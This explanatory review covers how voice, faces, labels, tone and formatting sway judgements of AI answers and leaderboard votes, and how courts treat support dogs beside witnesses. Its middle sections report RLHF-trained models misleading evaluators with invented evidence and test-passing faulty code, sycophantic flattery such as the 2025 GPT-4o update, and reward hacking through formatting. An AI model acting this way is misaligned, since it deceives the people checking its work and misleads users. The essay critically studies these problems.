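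People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more human-like, though by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25. But they did not rate it as more trustworthy overall, see less risk in relying on it, or say they were less likely to check its answers. The effect on perceived accuracy varied by topic and was more favourable to speech on health questions than on medication or careers.

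Using "I" had no overall effect, but it made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, and it had the opposite effect on answers about careers. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggests an expert when the topic is medication and a personal opinion when it is careers. They add that participants may have stopped noticing an opening line they saw 20 times.

People who found the system more human-like trusted it more. But competence was one of the five ratings in the human-likeness score, so the score and the trust rating partly measured the same thing, which makes the correlation weaker evidence.

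The voice is a fairly clean example of a non-evidentiary cue, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't make it any truer. The reason for its effect is less clear. People who heard the answers also read them, and getting them in both forms may have made them easier to follow. A comparison with an obviously mechanical voice would help show whether human-likeness matters. The researchers also didn't vary whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether speech made people worse at spotting errors.

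*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 1,530 people. Speech raised perceived accuracy, and the use of "I" had no general effect. Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, rated the system lower for accuracy, trust and human-likeness than older people did, but the voice had a similar effect in all four generations. That similarity is somewhat at odds with *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint that found people under 30 no longer treat computers as social actors but many older adults still do. The 2026 study's design is so close to that of the 2024 study that it's safer not to count their results as independent.

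An appealing voice may also matter more when the system performs well. In a 2018 experiment by Torre and others, which Cohn and colleagues describe, participants invested more money with a system that had a standard southern English accent than with one that had a regional accent such as Liverpool's, but only when the system gave them good returns.

### Enjoyment and perceived security

Human-like voices are also linked to how safe people think an assistant is to use. According to the University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*, human-like voice qualities make voice assistants more enjoyable, and this enjoyment reduces both the security risk people perceive and their intention to stop using the assistant.

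It is unclear whether the researchers assigned people different voices or asked them how human an assistant sounded. If they only asked, enjoying an assistant may have made its voice seem more human, rather than the reverse. Random assignment would show whether a more human voice increases enjoyment, but not whether enjoyment reduces worry, because people who like gadgets may both enjoy an assistant more and worry about it less. NJIT's *Voice Assistants 'Like Us' Affect How Users Process Misinformation, Study Suggests* reports that users also enjoy an assistant more when they relate to its personality.

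A pleasant voice doesn't make a device more secure, so if it lowers people's sense of risk, it biases their judgment of the product. It doesn't follow that they would believe more of what the assistant tells them.

### An AI manager with a face

People trusted a computer more when it had a more human-like face, according to a 2008 study by Gong that Cohn and colleagues cite. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, examined whether a face also brings gender stereotypes. In two preregistered experiments, participants had two minutes to pick out a robber from five similar cartoon characters, first alone and then again in a team of three with a chat box. The researchers told them that an AI manager would judge their performance and give the best player a £0.50 bonus, but in fact chose the winner at random. Participants then rated the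 manager from 0 to 10 on trustworthiness, competence, fairness and suitability as a leader and as a teammate, and rated how willing they would be to work in a similar team again.

In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a one-sentence description of the manager. The competent manager solved problems well and took the initiative, while the less competent one struggled with complex problems and preferred guidance. Only the pronouns indicated gender, and some participants read about "the manager" with no gender given.

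In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw a face instead. The researchers made the faces by *reverse correlation*, a technique for turning people's mental images into pictures. They showed 152 people pairs of noisy versions of the same face and asked which looked more like, for example, a highly competent woman. They averaged the chosen images into one face for each combination of gender and competence, then blended the male and female faces to make gender-neutral ones. Another 226 people rated the resulting faces.

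| Intended gender | Femininity, competent face | Femininity, less competent face | Competence, competent face | Competence, less competent face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 7.08 | 7.50 | 6.61 | 5.74 |
| Neutral | 5.03 | 6.11 | 6.09 | 5.12 |
| Male | 2.69 | 5.16 | 6.18 | 4.28 |

The faces differed in the intended directions but did not fully separate gender from competence. The less competent male face looked about as feminine as the competent neutral one. The less competent faces were also blurrier, so some raters may have been responding to image quality.

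In both experiments, people's ratings depended most on whether the manager had picked them. When the manager was presented in text, describing it as competent slightly raised ratings of its competence, leadership and teamwork, and people's willingness to work with it. Its gender made no detectable difference. When the manager had a face, people who saw it as feminine rated it as more competent and trustworthy than people who saw it as masculine. How competent the face was meant to look made little difference. In the face experiment, whether people were picked explained roughly 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in trust and competence ratings, while perceived gender explained less than 1 per cent.

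Han and colleagues had expected bias against female managers, partly because an earlier study by Cui and Yasseri had found that female AI managers were judged more harshly after unfavourable decisions. The faces produced the opposite result, mainly among people who had won the bonus. The evidence that winners differed from losers is weak, though, because the tests for whether the effect of gender depended on the outcome weren't significant.

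The gender result also does not come from comparing randomly assigned groups. Many participants disagreed with the researchers about which faces looked male or female, so Han and colleagues grouped people by how feminine or masculine they said the manager looked. Participants answered that question after learning whether they had won. Someone who already distrusted the manager may have been more likely to see it as masculine, which would produce the same correlation even if the face did not cause the distrust.

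The paper concludes that faces reduce the influence of information about competence, but nobody in the face experiment read the description, so there was no such information for a face to override. A competent-looking face is weak evidence of how well software can judge a puzzle, and people who ignored it were arguably being sensible. The two groups also answered different questions. The text group rated how competent the manager's evaluation had been, while the face group rated how competent the manager "appears", with its picture on the screen. That wording encourages people to judge the face. A much better test would have given everyone the same description and questions and shown a face to only half of them.

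These results concern trust and perceived competence. They don't show that a face makes people believe false statements. The manager made no factual claims and its decision was random, so participants had nothing to check and the researchers had no correct rating to compare with theirs. To test factual judgement, an experiment would have to present both right and wrong answers, each with and without an avatar. The result would matter wherever people have to judge what an avatar tells them, including in court.

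### Who readers think wrote it

Labels are even easier to test than faces, because a few words above a passage can change its apparent author. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells the same trivial story in 99 ways. The researchers took 30 of the retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and a science-fiction version, and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plain opening account in each of the same styles.

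Each of 556 people compared five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the true labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4"), and the third saw those labels swapped. The researchers also gave the task to 13 AI models. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's passage.

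| Labels | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Readers' preference for GPT-4's text over Queneau's was 13.7 percentage points higher with swapped labels than with true ones. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered the AI's share by 7.5 points and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. Without labels, readers preferred the AI's passages by a small but statistically significant margin, and with true labels they had no significant preference. A study comparing AI and human writing can therefore reach a different conclusion depending on whether readers know which is which.

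It is unclear how much of the shift is a reaction to AI, because the human label also named a celebrated author, Queneau. A reader who couldn't decide between two Cockney passages might reasonably have chosen the one credited to him, since he invented the exercise. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a shift of similar size, but only among the AI models. The shift among human readers could therefore reflect dislike of AI, respect for Queneau, or both.

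It also measured mostly taste, since there is no agreed answer to which passage is better Cockney. The exception is the lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case *e*. Wright's translation never uses *e*, while GPT-4's version contains it nine times, so a reader could find the better match by looking for *e*s. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's faulty text. With the labels swapped, so that it carried Queneau's name, 6 of 33 did. The AI models chose the faulty text more often with swapped labels (23 of 36 runs) than with true ones (11 of 38).

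So there's no sign that a famous human name made people overlook the broken rule. But the drop from 12 readers to 6 could easily be chance, and this is one style out of 30. The same caution applies to the styles where labels seemed to affect people most, such as "Tactile", where swapping the labels raised the AI's share by 33 points. Each style had only about 30 people per group, so chance alone can produce differences of 20 points or more.

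Haverals and Martin cite other experiments that found similar reactions to labels. People rated identical articles as less meaningful, competent and trustworthy when they were credited to a machine, and found the same piece of music less moving or skilful when they believed a computer had composed it. These findings concern liking and perceived quality, not how well readers tell true statements from false ones.

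### When a label is evidence

As with a warm tone, whether an AI label is irrelevant depends on what the reader is judging. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* asked people about the character of someone who had sent a message, rather than about the message itself. In its first study, 119 participants read an apology or an accusation from a friend called John, with or without a label saying that AI had helped write it. They then rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to communicate that way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers combined the two ratings:

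evidence of warmth = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

A message that rates 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one scores 0.8, so it is good evidence that the sender is warm. A score of 0.5 means the message isn't evidence either way. The AI label weakened the evidence in both directions, making an apology a weaker sign of warmth and an accusation a weaker sign of coldness. In a second study, the label lowered ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies, but not for boasts and accusations.

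The label did not hurt the sender every time, so a simple dislike of AI doesn't explain the participants' judgments. Their reasoning is defensible, because a person who writes their own apology has probably put more thought into it than one who asked a chatbot. The label is therefore weak evidence about the sender, though not about whether the apology is clearly written.

People can also think less of a source without resisting its arguments. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* cites two studies, by Aydin and Malle (2024) and Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in which arguments attributed to an AI persuaded people as well as those attributed to a human, even though readers trusted the AI less. Haverals and Martin cite work in which people judged AI arguments less convincing once they knew the source. Both findings can be true if knowing the source lowers readers'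 ratings of an argument but not how much it changes their minds. A researcher who collected only the ratings would then wrongly conclude that the label had made the arguments less persuasive.

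## How far do tone and formatting move leaderboards and model training?

A slight preference for cheerful or tidy answers starts to matter when a leaderboard or training run combines thousands of votes. One of the most widely cited leaderboards opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site of the same name, where a visitor types any question and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one answer, or chooses "tie" or "both are bad", and can keep talking to both models before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. Hiding the names removes the effect of an authorship label, but voters still see each answer's length, layout and tone. They also get no marking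 scheme, because it would be hard to get so many different people to apply one consistently.

### From votes to a ranking

The site turns votes into scores with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each AI model a strength, β, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a strength gap of 0.5 gives the stronger one about 62 per cent of the wins. A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Because all models are on one scale, the method can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never matched directly. Reward models use the same formula for single answers.

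Leaderboards usually convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one and a strength gap of 0.1 is about 17 points. Leading models are often this close. In an example ranking published with *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's open-source ranking code, seven consecutive models from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Meta lie within about 18 points. The top one would be expected to beat the bottom one only about 53 per cent of the time, so a small bias could reorder them.

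### Taking style out of the score

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by the group that then ran the arena, introduced *style control*, a statistical adjustment that estimates model quality while holding measured features of style constant. It adds a term to the formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here z is the set of style differences between the two answers, and γ is the weight that voters appear to give each one. The 2024 version measured length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted headers, lists and bold passages.

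For each feature, LMSYS calculated (A − B) / (A + B), where A and B are the two answers' values, so the same difference counts for more when the answers are short. A 20-token difference comes to about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20. LMSYS then "normalised" the result. The post doesn't define the term, but it usually means dividing by the standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical difference between two answers. This reading fits LMSYS's remark that coefficients need normalising before anyone can compare them.

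The coefficient for length was 0.249 in 2024 and 0.2381 in a 2025 version of the analysis, but converting it to a win rate requires knowing its unit. If one unit is a standard deviation, a model whose answers are one unit longer than those of an equally strong rival would win about 56 per cent of the votes, since σ(0.2381) is 0.559. That advantage equals about 41 Elo points, more than twice the spread of the seven models above. If LMSYS's normalising left the ratio unchanged, an answer twice as long as its rival would win only about 52 per cent of the time.

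The adjustment works because a model's strength is fixed while the length of its answers varies from question to question. If a model does better against the same rival when its answers are unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length and then removes length's contribution from every battle. Suppose model A always writes one unit more than model B and wins 60 per cent of their battles. With a length coefficient of 0.2381, A would win about 54 per cent if their answers were equally long.

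The 2024 adjustment changed the middle of the ranking more than the top. The two leading models, from OpenAI and Google, kept their places. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, fell from 6th to 11th, and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Users had wondered why small models were beating larger ones that seemed better in practice, and these changes explained it.

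Length had by far the largest coefficient, but formatting could matter more for a particular model. Adjusting only for length moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, while adjusting only for formatting moved it up eight. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression included length, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

LMSYS acknowledged that length may correlate with quality. On a reasoning question, for example, showing the working makes an answer longer and may also make it better. If a model wins more often on the questions where it shows its working, the regression attributes some of those wins to length, so the style-controlled score can penalise the model for a real strength. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would avoid this problem.

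### Do cheerful replies win votes?

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emojis and tone. The researchers had noticed that recent models in the arena seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five tones, and told it to ignore what the user had written. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic and encouraging, and "neutral" meant calm and factual.

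The table gives their coefficients from the full analysis and from one that left out length and formatting. The last column converts each full-analysis coefficient into a win rate for two equally strong models that differ by one unit of that feature.

| Feature | Coefficient, all features | Coefficient, tone and emojis only | Win rate, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – | 55.9% |
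| Headers | 0.0290 | – | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – | 50.5% |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – | 50.3% |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 | 49.9% |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 | 50.7% |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 | 50.4% |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 | 48.9% |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 | 49.9% |

Positive tones helped and neutral ones hurt, but both had much less effect than length. Emojis made almost no difference once the regression accounted for tone. The gap between very positive and neutral tones shrank from 0.088 in the smaller analysis to 0.054 in the full one, so more than a third of the apparent benefit of cheerfulness arose because cheerful replies were also longer or more heavily formatted.

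The adjustment still changed the ranking. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. Those changes reflect all the features together, so they don't show the effect of tone alone.

Chen and colleagues also reported simple win rates, in which the effect of tone looks much larger. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that these included replies to users who had asked the chatbot to "roast" them, and who therefore wanted a harsh answer.

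The 64 per cent figure doesn't account for which models wrote the replies. If newer models are both better and more cheerful, cheerful replies will win more often even if voters don't care about tone. The regression does account for each model's strength. Taken at face value, its 0.054 gap would turn an even contest between a very positive reply and a neutral one into about 51 to 49. The true effect could be larger, because dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the coefficient of a rare category. But even if the two replies differed on each of these tones in only one battle in ten, the split would be about 54 to 46.

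Chen and colleagues call their analysis observational and warn that answers with a positive tone may also be better. This could happen within a single model, since a chatbot may sound more enthusiastic when it can fully solve a problem than when it has to explain why it can't. Controlling for each model's strength doesn't remove this link between tone and quality. The study is evidence of a small association between tone and votes, but the causal effect of tone could be even smaller.

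### What leaderboards adjust for now

Arena still uses the Bradley–Terry model with added features for style, according to its *FAQ*. It publishes rankings with and without style control for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards. The two rankings measure different things, so a company that advertises its place on a leaderboard ought to say which one it means.

The right adjustment also depends on the task. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site made the unadjusted ranking the default for web search because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it began counting votes from a new kind of battle, in which the site interrupts a normal conversation and offers answers from two models. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to, so Arena added a term to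 the formula for each preference. An answer's position on the screen is clearly a non-evidentiary cue, but the preference for the same company may not be, since such a model might continue the conversation more naturally.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, launched a rival leaderboard within its own chat application. The application occasionally shows a user two answers, one from the model they have been using and one from a competing model. In the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20 per cent of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 per cent. Length differences that large are extreme, and the raw rates again don't account for which models wrote the answers.

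Scale adjusts its leaderboard for length, formatting and loading time. Adjusting for all three moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat from 2nd to 1st. Adjusting for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th, but adjusting for all three left it in 9th. The model often returned plain text when Scale's application called it, so voters may have been marking it down for the way it was connected to the application.

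Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale suspects that people take a wait as a sign of careful thought, which it sometimes is. Versions of Claude that reason at length before answering are slower, and Scale found that they did better on difficult questions. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. The adjustment may have partly corrected a bias and partly penalised the model for reasoning that improved its answers.

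In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that, unlike these controls, accounts for whether answers are true. AI systems extract the claims in each answer that someone could verify on the web, search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality. The ranking combines these results with the votes, giving factuality a default weight of 25 per cent.

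Arena checked more than two million claims this way and judged 87 per cent of those in ordinary chat to be true. Models that voters liked more also tended to be more factual, but the correlation was weak. Most of the top models by votes fell as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's and xAI's models generally held steady or rose, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or fell.

This is the most direct evidence so far that a model's rank on a vote-based leaderboard is a poor indicator of its factual accuracy. It doesn't show that style is the reason. Voters also care whether an answer addresses their question, and a refusal contains no false claims but is rarely what they want. If the models differ only slightly in accuracy, the correlation between votes and accuracy would be weak even if voters checked every fact. The average also counts a wrong date the same as a wrong drug dose,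 and the AI systems that check the claims make mistakes.

"Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," Arena argues, because communicating well is part of a chatbot's job. This is fair, because the site asks voters which answer they prefer, and headings can help a reader find what they need. But rewarding style becomes a problem when people read the result as a ranking of knowledge or reasoning, or if attractive presentation makes voters miss errors they would have minded. Arena itself names the second as the deeper worry.

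### How a taste for formatting gets into training

In July 2026 Arena introduced a service that can rank models without new human votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. The service uses reward models built from millions of users' votes. Like the reward models that developers use in RLHF, these can reflect voters' formatting preferences as well as their judgements of substance.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, followed this process from the data to the trained model. They first compared winning and losing answers in about 50,000 arena votes. Winners averaged 192 words and losers 160. Bold text appeared in 7.6 per cent of winners and 4.5 per cent of losers, and lists in 39 and 32 per cent respectively. In another dataset, judged by GPT-4, bold text appeared in 43 per cent of winners and 17 per cent of losers.

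Zhang and colleagues describe both people and GPT-4 as strongly biased, but these comparisons have the same weakness as the leaderboard analyses, since better answers may simply use more lists. They ran a cleaner test on AI judges, removing one kind of formatting from answers and asking which version was better, with 200 pairs for each kind. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold text 89.5 per cent of the time and the version with a list 76 per cent. Reward models varied. One favoured bold text 98 per cent of the time but showed no preference about lists, and another preferred answers without bold text or emojis. People weren't given these matched pairs, so the study's evidence about human preferences is much weaker than its evidence about AI judges.

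They then deliberately introduced a bias. First, they deleted every answer containing the format under study from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. That model chose the version with a list 51 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected with no preference. Next, they added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in formatting and the formatted one was always preferred.

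| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text (bold pairs added) | Prefers lists (list pairs added) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7 per cent is at most about 500 pairs. A few hundred consistent judgements were enough to create a strong preference.

A few careless annotators would not necessarily do the same damage. The planted pairs were perfectly consistent, and the rest of the data contained no examples of the format to counteract them. Human raters disagree with one another, and an ordinary dataset includes badly written answers with plenty of bold text. The experiment more closely matches the case of a new or rare format, where a small group of raters with a shared taste might determine how the reward model treats that format everywhere.

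In the last step, Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train a chatbot. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, wrote five answers to each question. The reward model picked the best and the worst, and the researchers trained the chatbot to favour the best. Afterwards the chatbot used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model had been trained on data with formatted answers removed.

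Methods that repeat this cycle, with the chatbot writing new answers and the reward model scoring them during training, increased the formatting further. After one round with 20,000 questions, a chatbot trained this way had about as much excess formatting as one trained once on 60,000. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that adding bold text is much easier than improving an answer. A chatbot rewarded for both will learn to add bold text first, and each new batch of answers gives it another chance to exploit the same weakness.

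This experiment covered only small models and simple formats. It didn't test tone, which should be able to influence training in the same way because a reward model can recognise enthusiasm as well as it can a list.

### When training rewards agreement and persuasion

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for bias in existing human preference data. They took about 15,000 comparisons made for Anthropic, had a language model describe how the two answers in each differed, and used those descriptions to predict which answer the person had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors that an answer would be chosen, with the other described features held constant. In further tests, both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

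This regression is closer to the concern about training than the planted bias is, because nobody arranged for answers that agree with the user to be preferred. But it is another observational analysis, and it relies on a language model's description of each answer. Users' beliefs are also often true, and a good answer should then match them. The tests with false beliefs are therefore more informative than the regression.

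In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's outputs. Evaluators had between three and ten minutes to decide whether the model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. RLHF made the model better at convincing evaluators but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

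So the training made the people checking the model less reliable, although nobody had told the model to mislead them. Tone alone wasn't responsible, because the content changed too. The trained model argued more coherently for wrong answers and supported them with selected or invented evidence. Its faulty programs were more likely to pass the simple tests that evaluators tried. An evaluator with three minutes could understandably miss such errors. The study shows that optimising for approval can make errors harder to find, and a confident or friendly manner is only one way that could happen.

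### Two models from April 2025

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version of Maverick, one of those models, that it had entered in the arena ("Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental") was not the version the public could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for inspection, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and tightened its policies.

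The statement gives no details of what Meta had changed, but the changes may have involved style and tone. The experimental model was one of two that Chen and colleagues, in an analysis from the same month, singled out as falling after they adjusted for both. The experimental Maverick scored 6 points above Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in LMArena's example ranking, while the public Maverick scored 28 points below a preview version of Flash on Scale's leaderboard. The two sites have different voters and methods, so this comparison is only weak evidence of how much the customisation raised Maverick's score.

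Arena's rules are now stricter. Under its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants a score listed before a model's release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously, and Arena shares conversation data with them to help them improve. A company can therefore find out which style wins votes and release a model that has it. The listed score would accurately describe the released model, but voters' taste in style can still directly shape products.

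On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their ideas so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users gave during ordinary use of ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

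Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Users who gave a flattering reply a thumbs-up may well have reported their reaction accurately. Collecting more of those ratings would not have revealed the problem, because the ratings were part of the cause. However, OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the thumbs-up signal from the other changes, so how much the signal contributed remains the company's own estimate.

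## How have courts dealt with support dogs and comfort items beside witnesses?

Jurors, like people who rate AI answers, judge statements delivered in a particular manner and setting. American courts have long had to decide which parts of the setting are fair. One recurring dispute is over what or whom a frightened witness may have beside her. She may hold a doll or a teddy bear, or sit with a parent or victim advocate. Many courtrooms now also allow a *facility dog*, a trained dog that accompanies a vulnerable witness during interviews or testimony. Defence lawyers object that such companions sway the *fact-finder*, the jury or judge who decides what happened, without being evidence.

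A guide dog called Sheba comforted abused children at a victims' bureau in Queens, New York, in 1989, according to McDermott, Marsh and colleagues in *From the Doghouse to the Courthouse*. The practice spread only after 2003, when a Seattle prosecutor, Ellen O'Neill-Stephens, began bringing a dog to court. Her Courthouse Dogs Foundation counted 41 such dogs in 19 states around 2013, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Comfort dogs in courthouses lead to divide between judges, defenders*. By 2021 there were about 265 in 41 states, according to the ABA Journal's *As more courts use facility dogs, some defense lawyers object*. One of them, a black Labrador in Chicago called Hatty, lies in the witness box, where children can rest their feet on her back and jurors may never see her, though in other trials jurors have been able to see the dog much more clearly.

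### The argument over the dog

Defence lawyers argue that most people like dogs and that jurors may transfer that feeling to the witness, as the halo effect would predict. The dog's presence also suggests that the witness needs comfort because someone has harmed her, and in many of these trials the jury has to decide whether anyone did. "It puts a thumb on the scales of justice," the defence lawyer Cynthia Orr told the ABA Journal. Maria Heller, a public defender in Pennsylvania, objected particularly to the name "comfort dog", because it implies that there was a trauma.

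Finally, the defence can't cross-examine the impression a dog makes on jurors. If they conclude that a girl who strokes a dog must be telling the truth, the defence has no statement to challenge. Pressing her on why she needs the dog could easily make jurors more sympathetic to her.

A support dog could also bias jurors against a witness. McDermott and colleagues list the worry that a dog might calm a witness so well that jurors think she wasn't seriously harmed or that she was coached.

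A support dog is at best weak evidence that a witness is anxious, and anxiety is a poor guide to whether her account is accurate, since a truthful child and a mistaken one may both be terrified of a courtroom. The dog's presence also depends on whether a prosecutor asked for one and a judge agreed, and neither decision is evidence of what happened.

Supporters reply that the alternative may be no testimony at all. In a South Dakota case, a child called to testify stayed at the back of the courtroom, crying. In Oregon, another child couldn't answer questions until her foster mother joined her on the stand. Holder (2013), in *All Dogs Go to Court*, points out that prosecutors often drop cases when a child won't testify. Holder adds that a dog interferes less with the defendant's rights than closed-circuit television does, because the witness still faces him in the courtroom and his lawyer can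 still question her there.

A support dog may change what a witness says as well as how jurors feel about her, which makes any bias harder to measure. The same problem arises when a rewrite changes an answer's facts along with its tone. If the witness remembers more and answers more clearly with the dog there, a jury that believes her more is responding to better evidence. The defence has a legitimate complaint about the added sympathy, but a weaker one about the added detail. Orr would reject even that distinction, because she believes a trial exists to test witnesses and that making that test gentler in any way is wrong.

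### What counts as unfair prejudice

*Unfair prejudice* is the risk that a fact-finder will decide on an improper basis, such as sympathy or disgust, rather than on what the evidence proves. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial just because it harms the defendant, since all good prosecution evidence does. American judges assess the look of the courtroom itself with a constitutional test that grew out of cases about prison clothes and police guards.

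In *Estelle v. Williams* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not compel a defendant to stand trial in clothes plainly marked as prison issue. The Court reasoned that the clothes would remind jurors of the defendant's detention throughout the trial and served no essential purpose, creating "an unacceptable risk" of "impermissible factors coming into play". Williams, who had worn such clothes at his trial in Texas, still lost because neither he nor his lawyer had objected at the time. The Court noted that some defendants choose to wear jail clothes in the hope of winning sympathy, so the clothes don't always bias jurors against the defendant.

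The U.S. Supreme Court's *Holbrook v. Flynn* (1986) concerned four uniformed state troopers who sat behind six defendants at their robbery trial. Under the Court's test, if a courtroom arrangement is inherently prejudicial, as shackles are, the state must justify it with an essential interest specific to that trial. Otherwise, the defendant must show that it actually prejudiced the jury.

The court held that the troopers' presence was not inherently prejudicial. Shackles mark a defendant as someone to be kept apart from other people. But jurors can explain guards in several ways, including as protection against trouble from outside, or may think nothing of them. By the same reasoning, jurors might take a dog to mean that the witness is a victim, or only that she is young and courtrooms are frightening. Each additional innocent explanation weakens the claim of inherent prejudice.

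The trial judge in *Flynn* had relied on prospective jurors' answers. Of the 54 he asked, 51 said the troopers did not lead them to infer guilt. The U.S. Supreme Court gave such assurances little weight, since jurors "will not necessarily be fully conscious" of an arrangement's effect on them. The students who firmly denied that liking a teacher had affected their other ratings appear to support the Court's view.

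But the Court was also reluctant to use experiments. The defence cited a 1978 study in which simulated jurors were more likely to convict a defendant who either wore prison clothes or had guards than one who had neither, but favoured defendants who had both. The Court called the results "curious and concededly tentative" and chose to rely, for the time being, on its own experience and common sense. That was a reasonable response to one puzzling study, but it left judges to estimate an influence that they themselves say jurors can't reliably report.

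In *Carey v. Musladin* (2006), members of a murder victim's family had sat in the front row at the trial wearing buttons with his photograph. The U.S. Supreme Court said that it had applied the test only to state-sponsored practices, and that the effect of spectators' conduct remained an open question. Justice David Souter, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, thought the test plainly covered the buttons. They were not evidence, and he called a juror's urge to ease a family's grief by convicting "the paradigm of improper consideration". A dog that a prosecutor requests and a judge allows is more like the troopers than the buttons, because the state put it there.

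### Dolls and teddy bears

Courts drew much of their reasoning about support dogs from earlier rulings on toys. The Washington Supreme Court's *State of Washington v. Timothy Dye* (2013) reviews many of those earlier rulings. In *State v. Cliff* (Idaho, 1989), a child had dry heaves while testifying at a preliminary hearing and had to be taken to the restroom. The appeal court approved of her holding a comfort item at trial. It set no formal test of need, but the record left little doubt that she would struggle without help.

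In *State v. Hakimi* (Washington, 2004), two young girls accused their babysitter, Morteza Hakimi, of molesting them, and he asked the judge to keep a doll off the witness stand. An expert in interviewing children testified that girls of about nine may feel safer holding a toy. After weighing that benefit against the possible harm to Hakimi, the judge allowed the doll on the understanding that nobody would ask questions about it. He doubted that it would prejudice "anyone at all", but this was his own view of jurors, as the expert's testimony concerned the doll's effect on the girls. The appeal court upheld his decision.

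The Wyoming Supreme Court reached the same result in *Smith v. State* (2005), where a child held a teddy bear. According to Holder, the court found that the benefit to the witness outweighed any prejudice.

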